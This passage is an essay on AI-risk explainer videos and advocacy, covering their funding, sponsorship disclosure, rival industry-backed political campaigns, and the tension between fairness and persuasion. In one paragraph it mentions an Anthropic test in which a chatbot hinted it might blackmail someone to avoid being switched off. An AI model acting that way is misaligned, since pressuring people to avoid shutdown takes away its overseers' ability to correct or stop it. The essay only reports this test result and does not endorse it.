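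The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is bold, but it keeps the argument conditional. It doesn't predict when anyone will build superintelligence, so a delay wouldn't refute it.

Several of the faults would have been easy to avoid. Floyd could have introduced Agent-3 by saying that the authors gave 2027 about one chance in five, which would have added three seconds to a 35-minute video. Including the missing step about resources would have taken perhaps a minute. Even MIRI's advertisement probably had room for a reason. Herd, defending the advertisement, gives one that an actor could say in about five seconds: companies are building something smarter than people that doesn't always do what people want.

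## Is this education or campaigning, and who pays for it?

A teacher can be satisfied with a student who understands an argument and rejects it, but a campaigner usually can't. Many makers of explainers want to do some of both, and viewers may not know which they are getting. Four questions help to tell:

- Do the makers present the best case against their own conclusion?
- Do they say how sure they are?
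- Do they say who paid for the work?
- Do they leave viewers free to conclude otherwise?

A campaign will often fail the first and last tests, and that is acceptable, since nobody expects a charity that raises money for malaria nets to argue against them. The other two tests apply to everyone, because hiding doubts or funders misleads people even when the cause is good.

### Three examples

The *AI 2027* video is mixed, but closer to an opinion piece than a lesson. It includes people who dispute the scenario but understates how much they disagree with it, and its caveats come too late for most viewers. Floyd also encourages viewers to worry. 80,000 Hours publicly presents the channel as its own.

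The Future of Life Institute's web page *Protect what's human* mixes explanation with a call to action. Visitors see invitations to sign up for "action alerts" and to tell their families before they reach a section on what they need to know about AI. The institute describes the systems that companies are racing to build as "uncontrollable", while Robert Miles makes the weaker claim that nobody can be confident of controlling a superintelligence. The page is a campaign, but visitors can at least see whose it is because it is on the institute's own website.

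The news outlet Zeteo did better in September 2026 by publishing two essays on consecutive days. Nate Soares argued that the threat of extinction is real. Marx (2026) replied in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories attract press coverage and impress investors. Neither writer had to be balanced, because the editor had told readers about both essays and asked whether the warnings were overblown. But people may read only one of the essays, and Marx's was for paying subscribers.

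Hank Green also spreads the views across different videos. ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, and Green pointed The Philadelphia Inquirer to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But those interviews are on his personal channel, so people who watched the SciShow episode may never see them.

Even a maker with no sponsor has a reason to exaggerate. Drew Spartz told the Inquirer that one of his videos flopped at first. It covered a test by Anthropic in which a chatbot hinted that it might blackmail someone to avoid being switched off. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video then got 10 million views.

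### Who funds the explainers

The table lists grants and plans that funders or recipients have made public. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the largest grants. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Miles, and the nonprofit Manifund supported Michaël Trazzi's short clips.

| Funder | What the money was for | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Miles's videos, and media support for AI safety organisations | $60,000 | September 2020 |
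| Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | $285,000 | November 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | Short videos by Kurzgesagt | $2,978,000 | March 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | $1,000,000 | May 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | $1,495,355 | February 2024 |
| Manifund | Trazzi's clips | $2,000 a week | 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Creators in its accelerator | $100,000 a month (planned) | From 2025 |

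The 2024 figure for Rational Animations comes from Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* and is half the amount originally given in Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations Video Animation Costs*. With the lower figure, Open Philanthropy's three rounds of support total about $2.78 million, or 63% of the $4.4 million the channel told Abramovitch and Chen it had received. Another $400,000 came from the charitable fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed.

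The Kurzgesagt contract was for clips on services like TikTok, and only some were to cover effective altruism and humanity's long-run future. It is not evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for the studio's long 2024 video about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy says it doesn't usually publish pages about such contracts, so the list above probably misses some of the work it has paid for.

Funders usually want more than a well-informed public. Open Philanthropy offered its 2021 grants for outreach that would enlarge the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. A cartoon that asks nothing of its viewers may therefore have been funded as recruitment. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* lists the topics the institute has prioritised since September 2026, including the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to turn towards "a more pro-human path".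 A creator who doubted that this race exists would presumably struggle to get a grant. The institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and it gave a separate $250,000 to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media, according to its *AI Narrative Project* (2026).

The formula Abramovitch and Chen use to compare channels builds in the same preference, because it rates each message from −1 to 1 by how far the scorer agrees with it. A donor who wanted a pause in AI development might give about zero to a video that spent equal time on the cases for and against one. A donor who mainly wanted people to understand the debate could give the same video a 1, but only if they were content for some viewers to end up on the other side. Abramovitch and Chen also have a stake in the results, since both are involved in making Manifund's grants, as they disclose at the start.

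Fellowships fund creators rather than particular videos. Frame's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that 11 fellows, chosen from over 150 applicants, made more than 260 pieces of content in eight weeks, with an estimated 7 million views. Most of their content had to be about AI, but fellows could choose what to say about it. One of them, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI and jobs. Mox planned a similar paid fellowship for 20 people.

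The donors' other investments are also a reason for disclosure. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, both invested early in Anthropic. Political groups backed by Anthropic's competitors say that AI safety advocates promote rules that would favour the company. That suspicion is reasonable for rules that a big, cautious company could easily meet, but less reasonable for a halt to superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone.

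### What viewers are told

The Future of Life Institute requires the creators it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This is a good rule, but it doesn't specify whether creators must mention the funding aloud or can put it in a description that few people read. Grant pages are even less useful to viewers, who are unlikely to look up who paid for a cartoon.

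Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, said in September 2026 that a lobbying agency had offered her a large fee to tell viewers that AI was about to destroy humanity. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), the agency would not name its client and had already written the script, which specified the papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused the offer. This is one person's account, and nobody has traced the money, so it can't show how common such offers are or who makes them.

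Creators have a selfish reason not to disclose their sponsors. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined dozens of studies and found that disclosure makes people rate the content and its source as less credible. It also makes them more aware that someone is trying to persuade them, which is the purpose of disclosure. But people have to notice the disclosure first, and in *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans found that most people who read a labelled sponsored article did not recognise it as advertising. These studies are mostly about companies selling products, and viewers may be more forgiving of a nonprofit.

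### The campaigns on the other side

Supporters of faster AI development have spent far more, mostly on politics rather than explainers. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with over $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By April 2026, the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

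Its offshoot Build American AI is the closest equivalent to the groups that fund explainers. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes its plans to advertise in favour of federal rather than state regulation. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the offshoot had about $50 million in cash and was preparing to defend data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's accelerator would take over 40 years to spend that much.

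Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. It has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to collect their details, or a little over a dollar per name. The group's template letter asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations", though some of the advertisements said "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for stricter rules.

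The influencer campaigns were harder to see. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identifies over 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles about AI, most of them favourable to the industry. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, noticed that their links passed through a tracking address used by the marketing company Urban Legend. According to an archived copy of its 2023 terms, the company pays creators for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up. Dowdell found at least two dozen AI campaigns, each promoting one article, and only three of the articles were cautious about AI. Most posts did not mention payment, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

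The tracked links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence of who its clients were. The company declined to comment, and most of its campaigns have nothing to do with AI. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a critic of the AI industry.

The same outlet looked at the backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 tweets and found that accounts linked to the industry, its political groups and the White House did much to spread attacks on AI safety advocates. He selected accounts that were already making these attacks, so the analysis can't show what share of all the criticism came from them. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and Johnston accepts that AI safety groups are well funded too.

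Much of the election advertising had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Viewers would have had little reason to suspect that AI money had paid for either advertisement.

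AI companies and their executives also fund the case for regulation. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit in the Public First network, on condition that it doesn't use the money for elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PACs. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Public First Action had described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) puts the total from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals at over $180 million across both camps. The Future of Life Institute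 runs its own political campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026).

Spending has not reliably produced agreement. The two super PAC networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a single candidate for Congress in New York. He lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September.

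### Fairness against effect

Makers who want to be fair face a dilemma, because most people in AI Impacts' first poll lowered their estimate of the risk when they saw counterarguments. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999), a review of studies on other subjects, suggests a partial solution. Messages that raised objections and answered them were somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages, and people found them more credible. Messages that left the objections unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided messages.

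So makers lose little by including objections they can answer well. The dilemma remains for the other objections, which are the ones viewers most need to hear.

Some advocates argue that if AI could kill everyone within a few years, slow and balanced public education might finish too late, and that their opponents aren't waiting. Jeffrey Ladish told creators in Berkeley that he gets strangers in bars and airports interested by saying, "I think we might all die." He can say that honestly because he believes it, and a stranger in a bar can argue back. Urgency justifies this bluntness better than it justifies leaving out doubts. When there is less time, choosing the wrong policy does more harm, and people can't judge a policy well if campaigners have hidden what they are unsure about.

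Others think the campaigning has already done harm. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money flowing to both camps had polarised the field, so policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who helped found Leading the Future, was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home. An account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One alleged attacker is little evidence of how the book affects other readers, and Lehane has an obvious interest in making the accusation. Still, people who make explainers telling millions that they may all die should consider how the most desperate of them will respond.

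Disclosing funding may be worth the loss of credibility, even to a campaigner who cares only about winning. After Coxon resigned, critics accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. That accusation does more damage to a creator who hid a grant than to one who mentioned it at the start of the video.
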